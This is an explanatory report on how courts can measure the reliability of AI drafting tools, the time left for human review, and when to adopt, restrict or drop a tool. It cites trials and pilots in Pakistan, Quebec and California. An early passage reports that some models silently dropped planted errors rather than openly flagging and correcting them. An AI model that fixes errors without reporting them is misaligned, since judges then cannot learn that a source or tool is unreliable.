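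The difference matters to a court because an unreported error can return. If a clerk rewrites a paragraph and accidentally leaves out a false statement, the draft improves, but the judge still doesn't know that the brief or the AI tool is unreliable. The same false statement may also remain in another memo. Reviewers in a planted-error test should therefore have to flag each error and give the correct information. A test that checks only whether errors survive into the final order would also credit reviewers who left them out by chance.

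The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5 openly corrected the error in 53% of rulings with the basic prompt and 84% with the list of duties, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1% to 28%. Two other models did not improve. All of these results come from models, and the planted errors were simple facts, so they don't show how well a human judge would detect a misread precedent.

### What researchers have tested on sitting judges

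The largest experiment with generative AI in court took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, studied 1,559 trial judges and JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes and links its answers to the passages it found. They randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute sessions on how to use it and check its answers.
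- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

Judges in the first group used the tool far more than those in the second. The special training also shifted their requests towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where invented sources are a greater risk. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning by itself in only about a fifth of requests.

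This training may have reduced the number of errors that reached the judges, but the experiment didn't measure how many the judges caught. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) also notes that the researchers do not report how often the tool hallucinated.

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals and writing quality as evidence that decisions had not gotten worse. Courts with more trained judges had fewer appeals per resolved case, a difference of less than 1%. But a litigant who doesn't notice a fake citation has no reason to appeal over it. The data also cover only appeals within the trial courts, about nine months after the first judges' training, so they don't measure how often higher courts reversed decisions.

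A GPT model compared the writing quality of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment, based on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. Two lawyers' combined judgment agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time. Scores improved slightly, but this is not evidence of careful checking, because a fluent opinion can do well on all four criteria and still cite a case that doesn't exist.

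American experiments have tested a simpler kind of advice, a score that predicts whether someone released before trial will miss court or commit a new crime. In many places, judges receive such a score when deciding whether to release someone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges such a score, the Public Safety Assessment.

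*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this trial of 1,891 cases along with other research. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who didn't see them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions.

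The 70% figure doesn't prove over-reliance, because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway. Several studies found that judges often overruled the algorithm. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the algorithm's influence on judges fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

A reviewer who often overrules an algorithm isn't necessarily reviewing it well. In a study of 62 judges, some made better release decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having one only weakly predicted misbehavior.

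These findings offer only limited reassurance about AI drafts. A risk score is a single piece of advice on a decision that judges already know how to make, whereas a draft supplies the facts, the law and the wording. Judges who disagree with a score can decide differently, but if they doubt a sentence in a draft, they have to find the source and rewrite it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite experiments in which professional judges were prone to anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure or suggestion they saw. A finished draft could easily have the same effect.

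### Which aids improve detection

Direct quotes from the source are the most promising aid for reviewers. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people accept more wrong advice, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce over-reliance. They also cite an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

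The Los Angeles trial fits this pattern but can't confirm it, because students received the recommendations and the quotes together. A third group with recommendations but no quotes would have shown how much the quotes helped. Even a genuine quote can't reveal evidence that the assistant missed. It may give December as the date of the last payment when a page the assistant failed to find gives a different date.

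Checklists take little effort and are probably useful. In Los Angeles, students without the assistant rejected the request in 8 of the 11 reviews where a defect was serious enough to prevent judgment, whereas the court had rejected none of the six such cases in its sample of requests. The students had a checklist, but they also had more time and fresh training, so the comparison can't isolate the checklist's effect. In RI-Bench, the list of duties nearly tripled the rate of open corrections. This is better evidence that instructions matter, but it applies only to models.

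Warning people about AI errors can help, but it doesn't make an unreliable tool safe. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes than those told it was right 80% of the time. In the third experiment, a general warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

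A court can use its own audit results in the warning to reviewers. If 6 in 100 citations failed the last audit, the warning should give that number instead of "94% accurate". But Vicente and Matute tested an AI that was wrong far more often than a good citation tool is likely to be. For a tool that good, telling clerks that one citation in 200 is wrong might reassure them more than it alerts them.

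One of the EU AI Act's safeguards requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address system design and the setting in which people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

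The evidence on training is the most limited. The Pakistani experiment shows that training can change which tasks judges give to an AI, but it doesn't show whether training helps them notice more errors. The registered plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), describes a warning about hallucinations for the judges who received JudgeGPT with the general course. Those judges took a different course from the first group and had a tool that the third group lacked, so the design can't isolate the effect of the warning.

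Changing the order of work may also help. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites research in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A clerk could write down the main issue and the likely controlling cases before opening an AI draft. This would take up some of the time the tool saves, and nobody appears to have tested it on legal drafts.

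A court that wants to know which aid works for its own staff should test one at a time. Linked quotes are a good place to start, using two versions of each draft that are identical except that only one includes the quotes. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors without quotes and 80% with them, and each find is independent, the court would need about 82 planted errors in each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 citations per draft and errors in 2% of the citations, that requires about 205 drafts in each version, so most courts would have to run the test jointly with other courts.

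## Measuring whether time saved goes to review

A common answer to worries about AI drafts is that the judge will check them, which is partly a claim about time. If an order cites 40 sources and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. A court can find out whether anyone has those two hours and uses them for checking.

In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, suggests that AI help with administrative work and organising materials could give judges more time for contested issues. This prediction is plausible, but the time could just as easily go to deciding more cases. People may also check less as a tool gets better. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) cites research which found that better AI gave recruiters less reason to stay attentive.

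### Four things to measure

A court needs separate figures for:

- Drafting time: the minutes from opening the file to a complete draft, including research and time spent writing prompts.
- Review time: the minutes someone spends checking that draft against its sources.
- Correction time: the minutes it takes to fix what the review finds, including research to replace a bad authority.
- Matters handled: the number of orders the chambers finishes in the same period.

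The first three give the real saving on each order:

time saved = reduction in drafting time − increase in review time − increase in correction time

When a vendor claims that its product halves the work, the court should ask whether the vendor timed only the drafting or the whole task, including review. Even if the product does halve drafting time, that may be little evidence of how much total time it saves.

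### One chambers, 2,400 minutes a week

Suppose a chambers has 2,400 minutes a week for orders and writes 10 of them. Each takes 180 minutes to draft and 60 to review. An AI tool then halves drafting to 90 minutes. The time left for reviewing each order depends on how many orders the chambers now writes:

review time per order = (2,400 / number of orders) − 90

Each order has 40 citations, and each citation takes three minutes to check.

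| Orders a week | Drafting, per order | Left for review, per order | Citations staff can check | Total review in the week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, without AI | 180 min | 60 min | 20 of 40 | 600 min |
| 10 | 90 min | 150 min | 40 of 40 | 1,500 min |
| 11 | 90 min | 128 min | 40 of 40 | 1,410 min |
| 12 | 90 min | 110 min | 36 of 40 | 1,320 min |
| 16 | 90 min | 60 min | 20 of 40 | 960 min |
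| 20 | 90 min | 30 min | 10 of 40 | 600 min |

Staff can check every citation at 10 or 11 orders a week, but not at 12. At 16 orders, review time is back to 60 minutes per order, and at 20 it falls to 30. The tool still helps, because without it the chambers would have to cut its output to eight orders a week to check everything.

The court should report review time per order, because the weekly total can stay the same while the time spent on each order falls. If the chambers handles 20 orders a week with the tool instead of 10, and still spends 600 minutes on review, the time per order drops from 60 minutes to 30.

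Even 60 minutes of review may be less adequate than it was before, because a clerk who drafts without AI also reads cases while drafting. If that reading took 60 of the 180 drafting minutes, people used to spend 120 minutes with each order's sources, including review. At 16 orders with AI, they spend only the 60 minutes of review, unless someone also reads the cases while preparing the draft.

The limit of 11 orders also depends on the assumptions. It would rise to 14 if software did part of the checking and cut the average to two minutes per citation, and fall to eight if the average were five minutes. If two of the 40 citations are bad and each takes ten minutes to replace, full checking is possible only up to 10 orders, before counting time lost to false alarms.

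### Ways to measure the time

Each of the four main methods has a different weakness.

| Method | What it measures well | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timed task | Minutes to draft or check one document | The tester sets the workload, so saved time can't go to extra cases |
| Work diary | How staff divide the whole week | People forget, round up and record what they think they should be doing |
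| Software log | Which sources someone opened, and when | Opening a source isn't the same as reading it |
| Staggered roll-out | Changes in output and review time after the tool arrives | There are few chambers, and some staff use AI before their turn |

Timed tasks are the best way to find out how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time. The court can give reviewers the same draft with planted errors and allow them 30, 60 or 120 minutes. If they catch 70% of the errors in 60 minutes and 40% in 30, the court can see how much accuracy in review it would lose by moving from 16 orders to 20. A timed task can't show whether reviewers will get 60 minutes in an ordinary week.

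Staff can record their checking time in a diary, but drafting and checking often overlap, and staff who know that the court wants careful review may log more of it than they do. An app that asks staff at random moments what they are doing depends less on memory. The share of "checking" answers estimates the share of the week spent checking. If 25 of 100 prompts find someone checking, the estimate is 600 of the week's 2,400 minutes, or 60 minutes per order if staff handle 10 orders. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 35%, or roughly 40 to 84 minutes per order, so the court would need several hundred prompts for a useful figure.

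Software logs are more detailed. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) built a website that recorded every mouse click and, once a second, which part of a legal complaint was on a student's screen. They used these records to check whether students had scrolled to the end before judging the complaint. To allow for signature pages and similar material, they defined the end as the furthest point that at least 10% of students reached. In one of the three complaints, only about 15% got that far. The researchers note that complaints can be so formulaic that reading to the end may be unnecessary, so people could still disagree about whether someone read carefully enough, even with a precise log.

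If the log has no record of anyone opening or printing a cited case after the AI produced the draft, probably nobody checked the citation. A record that someone opened the case is much weaker evidence that they checked it, because the window may have stayed open while nobody was reading. Judge Wingate's new routine of printing every cited case would leave a complete record of the printing but wouldn't show whether anyone read the cases.

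In a staggered roll-out, chambers receive the tool at different times, ideally in random order. With 12 chambers, four could start in January, four in April and four in July. In February the court would compare the first four with the eight still waiting, so that a busy month affects both groups. This is the best way to see whether chambers spend the saved time on extra orders, especially if the court also collects logs or diaries. But 12 chambers are a small sample, however many orders they write, and one long trial can distort a chambers' figures for months. Waiting chambers may also have used AI already, as had most of the judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues.

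In making these measurements, the court should not assume that saved time is wasted if staff don't spend it on review. They may spend it on hearings or a difficult trial, or go home at a reasonable hour. The court has to record those uses too, or it will know only that the time did not go to review.

### Keeping the logs private

A log of sources opened can reveal a judge's thinking before the judge has decided anything. For example, the parties would want to know if chambers had opened six cases on one side's main argument and none on the other's. A losing party might also cite a log showing four minutes of review as a reason to overturn the order.

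The safest log therefore records only what the court needs to measure review: the number of citations in each order, how many of them someone opened after the draft existed, and the minutes between opening the draft and approving it. The court doesn't need search terms, case names or the sequence in which someone read the cases. Software can calculate the three numbers and then delete the detailed record. If the database vendor keeps its own research history, the contract has to cover that too, because deleting the court's copy won't remove it.

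The trials with students used two simple precautions that the court could copy. Nielsen and colleagues stored names and email addresses separately from the data on behaviour. Choi and colleagues kept the time records apart from the written work, so that the graders didn't know how long anyone had taken. Removing names gives less protection in a chambers with one judge and two clerks, because everyone can guess who is who. The court should therefore publish figures only for groups of chambers. As with planted-error tests, it should also keep the figures out of performance reviews and find out beforehand what it might have to disclose.

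### How much time AI saves in drafting

Choi and colleagues ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of whether a language model helps with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. They had first taken about two hours of video training and some short exercises.

| Task | Average time without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Minutes saved (95% interval) | Reduction |
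| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | 161 min | 122 min | 39 (13 to 64) | 24.1% |
| Contract | 70 min | 48 min | 22 (11 to 34) | 32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 37 min | 29 min | 8 (4 to 12) | 21.1% |
| Memo to a client | 244 min | 216 min | 29 (5 to 53) | 11.8% |

Grades hardly changed. Only the contract showed a statistically significant improvement, of 0.24 points on a four-point scale.

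The students recorded their own time and stopped when they felt comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney. The trial therefore leaves out the attorney's review, which a court most needs to know about. At three minutes a citation, the 29 minutes saved on the memo would be enough to check nine citations. The tasks also involved little research. The students received the four cases for the memo and the legal elements for the complaint, and had to find the law themselves only for the one-page handbook section. This gave GPT-4 much less opportunity to invent authorities.

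Choi and colleagues say their results are almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI can increase efficiency, since tools and users will both improve. That is reasonable for drafting but doesn't follow for the whole job, because the supervising attorney might need longer to review an AI-assisted draft than one a student wrote alone.

A 24% reduction, as in the complaint task, would cut drafting from 180 minutes to about 137. At 10 orders a week, that would leave 103 minutes for review, which is too little to check 40 citations. The chambers could check them all only by writing nine orders a week instead of 10.

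Newer tools appear to save more time. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues assigned students to use OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks. If productivity means output per hour, those gains cut the time for the same work by 33% to 57%, so halving the drafting time is a realistic assumption. But the quality of the work also improved, so some of the measured gain may reflect better work rather than time saved.

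A third Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, involved about 100 second- and third-year students. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the researchers were Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. The second finding is encouraging for review, because a clerk who doesn't understand the law can't spot a misstated holding however much time is available, but it doesn't measure review time.

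### How much time AI saves in reading and checking

Nielsen and colleagues tested AI assistance with reading rather than drafting. They randomly assigned 206 law students to four groups and had them read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them. One group had no AI. The others had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of important words, or both.

Students with highlighting alone took an average of 941 seconds, compared with 1,338 for students without AI, a reduction of 29.7%. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those without AI. They were slower than those with highlighting alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

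A one-sentence summary probably couldn't answer the detailed questions, so students who had only the summary still had to search the complaint. The result is weak evidence against longer summaries. It is better evidence that a tool can save time by directing people to the source, and reviewers need that direction too.

But the students had almost nothing to correct, because the researchers chose only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints in the pool, 58 met that standard, and a court would also have to deal with the other 42. The tool came from Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the researchers, although the contract guaranteed academic freedom. The data are from early 2022, so the model is old.

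Nielsen and colleagues also describe a small earlier study that timed how long checking took. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints for accuracy and writing. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their time per complaint by 44%, from 148 seconds to 83. It also increased their trust in the summaries. The study had no numerical measure of quality, so it can't show whether they checked more efficiently or just checked less. A court that sees review time fall after adopting a tool will face the same question, which it can answer by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

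Court staff may already have very little time. Worledge and colleagues estimate that research attorneys in Los Angeles have four minutes per default judgment. With more than a dozen requirements, that is less than 20 seconds for each. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how time varies between cases. Attorneys may spend one minute on a simple case so that they can spend ten on a difficult one.

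If staff spend four minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year, the total is 2,000 hours. At the annotators' pace of 14.1 minutes per case, it would be about 7,050 hours. Students using the AI assistant were about a quarter faster than those without it, but they still took roughly 4.3 minutes per case on seven broader requirements. An assistant like this might help staff do more of the required checking in their four minutes, but is unlikely to leave them spare time. Worledge and colleagues warn that if reviewers use all the available time with or without the assistant, a court will measure no time saved. The year-long study they are planning with the court could show whether accuracy improves instead.

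### The argument that checking cancels the saving

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers' duties of honesty and accuracy force them to check AI output manually, and that this burden grows with the efficiency gains, so the net value of AI would often be negligible. Yuvaraj rightly calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

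In the example, the tool saves 90 minutes of drafting. Checking all 40 citations takes 120 minutes, 60 more than the chambers used to spend on review. This leaves a net saving of 30 minutes per order, which 30 minutes of corrections would cancel. Yuvaraj's hypothesis would be true of that chambers but not of one whose orders contain ten citations.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that the paper has no time-and-motion data. It adds that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing. Those are fair points, but the critique has no timing data either. A reader's comment under it gives a good reason why checking AI work might take longer. Someone who looks for a case that doesn't exist may need a long time to be sure it isn't there, a problem that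 a junior colleague's memo rarely causes.

The paradox also describes what lawyers should do, which they may not do in practice. According to Liu and colleagues, lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. If a chambers skips the checking, the tool will appear to save a lot of time. A large measured saving can therefore mean that the tool is good or that nobody is reviewing its work, and only the figures for review time and planted errors can show which.

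The best reason to expect a net saving after review is that some answers are much quicker to verify than to find. In Los Angeles, the assistant saved students the most time on requirements that made them search several pages for a particular fact. It cut the time spent on the date of last payment by 34% and on the debtor's address by 31%. The defendant's agreement to the debt is in a predictable place, and the saving there was 7%, which could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce it.

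Checking a tool's output is quick mainly when the tool has found something. A reviewer can confirm a payment date in seconds by opening the quoted page. If the tool reports that the file contains no evidence of a payment, the reviewer may have to read the whole file. The same is true of a memo that reports no contrary authority because, as Williams points out, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

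Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little checking, from core legal work, which takes a lot. For a court, how hard an answer is to verify matters more than the type of task. For example, the date of last payment can decide whether a debt claim is too late, so the stakes are high, but a linked quote makes the date easy to check.

### The argument that cheaper drafting brings more filings

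Courts don't control how many cases people bring. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption because they made coal cheaper to use. Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to law. If AI makes a filing cheaper to write, people will probably file more, and courts will have more to check even if each filing contains fewer errors.

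Each filing may also take longer to check, since newer models cite more cases and more obscure ones. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the typical case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had been cited in more than 500 other documents, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. If AI drafting raised the number of citations in each of the chambers' orders from 40 to 60, full checking would take 180 minutes per order, and the chambers could fully check no more than eight orders a week, the same limit as without AI.

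There is good evidence that AI-written filings are becoming more common. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, describes a study of complaints in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which flagged text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

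Neither result shows that the number of filings has grown, since people may be using AI to write complaints they would have filed anyway. Debt collection cases in Los Angeles have increased, but the rise began at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Worledge and colleagues say only that debt buyers' use of AI may increase the number further.

More filings would also have some benefit, because some would come from people with good claims who couldn't afford a lawyer. AI can also make a filing easier to read. Williams notes that some judges see better organisation, though not better arguments, in filings from people without lawyers. A judge might spend less time working out what such a litigant wants and more time checking the citations.

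If the number of matters does rise, a chambers that insists on full checking will fall behind. With 16 new matters a week, checking every citation in all 16 orders would take 3,360 minutes a week, 40% more than the chambers has. At its limit of 11 orders a week, its backlog would grow by five matters a week, or about 250 a year, and delay harms litigants too.

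## Deciding whether to adopt, limit or drop a tool

An audit helps a court decide only if the court has already decided how to respond to each result. Before anyone runs the tool, the court needs to write down a limit for each measure and each task. Otherwise, people who like the tool and learn that 7% of its citations failed can easily find reasons to set the limit at 8%.

### Setting the limits

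The limits have to vary by task because the same error does different amounts of harm. Williams gives the example of fabricated citations, where the acceptable rate in an exploratory research memo differs from that in a filed brief. He leaves open how to choose the numbers. One way is to start from the number of errors the court could accept in finished orders and work backwards:

errors left per order = citations per order × failure rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

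If each order has 20 citations, the tool gets 2% of them wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones, about 4 errors remain in every 100 orders. If the reviewers catch only 60%, 16 remain. The court should calculate this separately for each grade of harm, since it can tolerate far more wrong page references than reversed holdings.

The error rate of staff working without AI is another useful guide. The court must also have the resources to run the test, because showing that fewer than 2% of citations fail requires checking at least 149 independent citations and finding no failures.

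The court shouldn't decide by the formula alone, because a bad tool can score well if its reviewers are good. A tool with a failure rate of 10% and reviewers who catch 98% of the errors would also leave 4 errors in 100 orders. But those reviewers would have to find two bad citations in every order, and in a busy week they would probably miss more. The court should set a minimum standard for each measure.

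### An illustrative scorecard

In this invented example, a court has tested one tool on three tasks. Each result is the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval, so a small, lucky sample isn't enough to pass.

| Measure | Case summary | Research memo | Draft order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 3% (limit 5%) | 8% (limit 10%) | **4% (limit 2%)** |
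| Disputed points presented as settled | 4% (limit 5%) | **12% (limit 5%)** | 3% (limit 3%) |
| Serious planted errors that reviewers catch | 75% (minimum 70%) | 78% (minimum 70%) | **62% (minimum 90%)** |
| Drafts that get the planned review time | 94% (minimum 90%) | 91% (minimum 90%) | **70% (minimum 95%)** |
| Decision | Adopt | Restrict | Refuse |

Results in bold miss the limit. The citation limit is loosest for memos because a clerk will read each case before using it.

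The tool's summaries pass the test. Its memos cite cases acceptably but too often present unsettled law as settled. The court therefore lets staff use the tool to find and list authorities, while a clerk writes the account of the law. The clerk still has to search for cases the tool missed.

Draft orders fail on three of the four measures. One hundred orders with 20 citations each would go out with about 30 bad citations. More time and a second reader might fix the two failures in review, but not the failure in the tool's citations. If the court had averaged the four success rates instead, draft orders would have scored 81% and passed a threshold of 80%.

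### New York's rules and the missing error rates

New York's courts already permit AI for some tasks and not others, but they have not set measured limits. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restricts all judges and court staff to approved products and requires training. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT among the approved products, though staff may not enter confidential information into the latter.

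Williams explains that approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Under the policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing or research because they may produce false citations and analysis. This precaution is sensible, but the same reason would apply to specialised research tools, which have also cited sources that don't support their answers.

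A separate rule, Part 161 of the court rules, covers what lawyers and litigants file. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added it, effective 1 June 2026. Lawyers may use AI without disclosing it but must carefully review the result, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026). Individual judges can also adopt a model rule included in Part 161. Under that rule, Williams reports, a signature on a filing certifies that the review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if it didn't.

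Williams studied these rules and bar association reports, ethics opinions and training materials. He found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. One course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide tells legal aid organisations to define success metrics that include error rates. Yet the state bar association has acknowledged that no independent studies or benchmarks are available.

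Williams argues that instead of that evidence, the institutions rely on procedure: training, checklists, review duties and certificates. His best example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. The lawyer then had to attend training courses on AI.

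One such failure doesn't prove that written policies are useless, because nobody counts the errors they prevent. But Williams is right that a certificate shows only that someone accepted responsibility for a filing. It doesn't show how many errors the review would catch.

### What local pilots have produced

Williams is nearly as critical of local pilots. He describes them as small tests on whatever data is at hand, with results that nobody records or shares. Defenders of pilots can reply that only a pilot shows how a tool performs on the court's own files and in its routine. Each order still needs human review. The argument for pilots is strongest when a court measures the right things and publishes the results. Courts in Québec and California have differed sharply on publication.

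The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) covers 22 volunteer judges who used nine specialised AI assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's guidelines for the pilot had five principles:

- No AI tool may influence a judge's decision.
- Case data must stay confidential.
- Judges must verify everything the assistants provide.
- Judges may use the assistants only for approved tasks, which exclude the final drafting of judgments.
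- The court can stop the project at any time.

The court also configured the assistants to refuse some requests, including those for draft judgments, legal opinions and summaries of long texts, but acknowledged that such instructions aren't foolproof. In the final survey, 6 of 19 judges reported using the assistants to summarise texts or documents, though these may have been short.

Staff tested each assistant on ten questions. The translator averaged 9.8 out of 10. The Criminal Code assistant averaged 7.8, with individual scores from 3 to 9. The five assistants that quoted legal texts always reproduced the expected passage word for word, but only 40% to 80% of their answers were complete.

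These scores are weak evidence for adopting a tool. The same person wrote the questions and graded the answers, and a tool that gets ten quotations out of ten correct could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. The court also dropped a planned control group because the weekly support for participants took too much work.

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations and called the problem marginal compared with the 893 sessions. But this count includes only hallucinations that someone noticed, and nobody planted errors to find out how many the judges would miss. The assistant that corrected citations invented an author's first name in one of its ten tests, while 91% of its user ratings were positive.

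Only 9 of the 19 judges agreed that the assistants' answers needed significant verification, although the rules required them to verify everything. That may be reasonable for rewording and translation, the most common uses, but it could also be an early sign of over-reliance.

Outsiders can see these weaknesses because the court published its methods and scores. Much less is public about two California pilots of Learned Hand, an AI assistant for judges that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in 10 states also use it.

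| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings | Research memos |
| Evaluation | Quarterly, with no detailed criteria made public | No set criteria or thresholds for expansion |

According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), a spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the court holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Those aims are reasonable, but without numerical thresholds nobody can tell what result would make the court stop using the tool.

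Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, said in the company's announcement of the Los Angeles partnership that the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation". As of May 2026, the company had not published results from its own tests for bias and accuracy. The same court worked with Stanford on the published audit of default judgments, so a more open evaluation is possible there.

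The lack of criteria matters more because the Los Angeles contract also lets the court use the tool in criminal cases, including on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. The court's executive officer said the court would not extend the tool to other areas until it had found the tool effective there. That is the right approach if the court tests each new task separately.

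### Rules based on risk

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises American state courts, has a framework that sorts court uses of AI into four levels of risk. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the lowest level covers routine work such as drafting emails, and the highest covers automated decisions about matters such as imprisonment, for which courts should not use AI at all. The framework can help a court decide how strict its limits should be, but the court still needs a test to show whether a tool meets them. Williams reports that NCSC experts recommend independent testing for "accuracy, reliability, and utility".

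Brazil has binding rules on how its courts use AI, based on the risk level of each use. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparative study, says the rules ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others. It likens the scheme to the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Purely administrative uses are not included. Providers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, but that figure can't replace a test on the court's own files. Courts that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

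Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A court in the EU should confirm which date is in force before signing a contract.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a tool, and the vendor can change the tool without the court's involvement. Shortly before the Québec pilot began, Microsoft updated the model behind the assistants. Their behaviour changed so much that the court had to retest all of them, which delayed the launch by several weeks. Later, the team had to reconfigure and retest some of them because of bugs, which interrupted the service.

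The Superior Court of Québec now recommends testing after every platform update, giving users a quick way to report problems, and having a formal procedure for suspending an assistant. It also advises treating maintenance as a permanent cost.

Changes outside the tool can also make a test result out of date. If a legislature amends a statute or a higher court overrules a case, an unchanged tool may start giving wrong answers, as Williams notes. The court also needs a new sample when it starts using the tool on a new type of file. If the workload doubles or experienced clerks leave, the court should repeat the tests of reviewers and review time, but it doesn't need to score the tool's citations again.

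When a vendor releases a new model version, the court can save work by running it and the old version on the same files. Suppose the results differ on 10 files, and the new version does worse on 9 of them. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that bad for the new one would occur about 1% of the time. The court should add some fresh files each time, because a vendor that has seen the old ones may have tuned the tool to them.

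### What the contract has to secure

Some of these tests are possible only if the contract allows them. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, recommend that courts negotiate together for better terms. They want contracts to require notice of material model changes and security incidents, forbid training on court data, require vendors to retain none of it, and restrict vendor staff's access to prompts. For an audit, the court also needs:

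- the old version for long enough to test the new one
- a record of the model version, settings, searches and sources behind each output
- permission to test the tool at any time, with planted errors and without the vendor's help
- permission to publish the results, including failures
- the right to leave without penalty if the tool misses the limits

A tool's search log can reveal problems that aren't visible in its output. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 analyse a federal agency's repeal of environmental regulations, which had drawn 88,800 public comments. The model produced a useful memo with citations in 18 minutes. The log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed important objections. If the vendor retains no data, the court has to store these logs itself, with the same protection as its other confidential records.

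The court also needs to know that it is testing the product its staff will use. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived. They recommend contracts that limit vendors' ability to treat judicial users differently. As a simple check, a court can also run some of the test from ordinary staff accounts.

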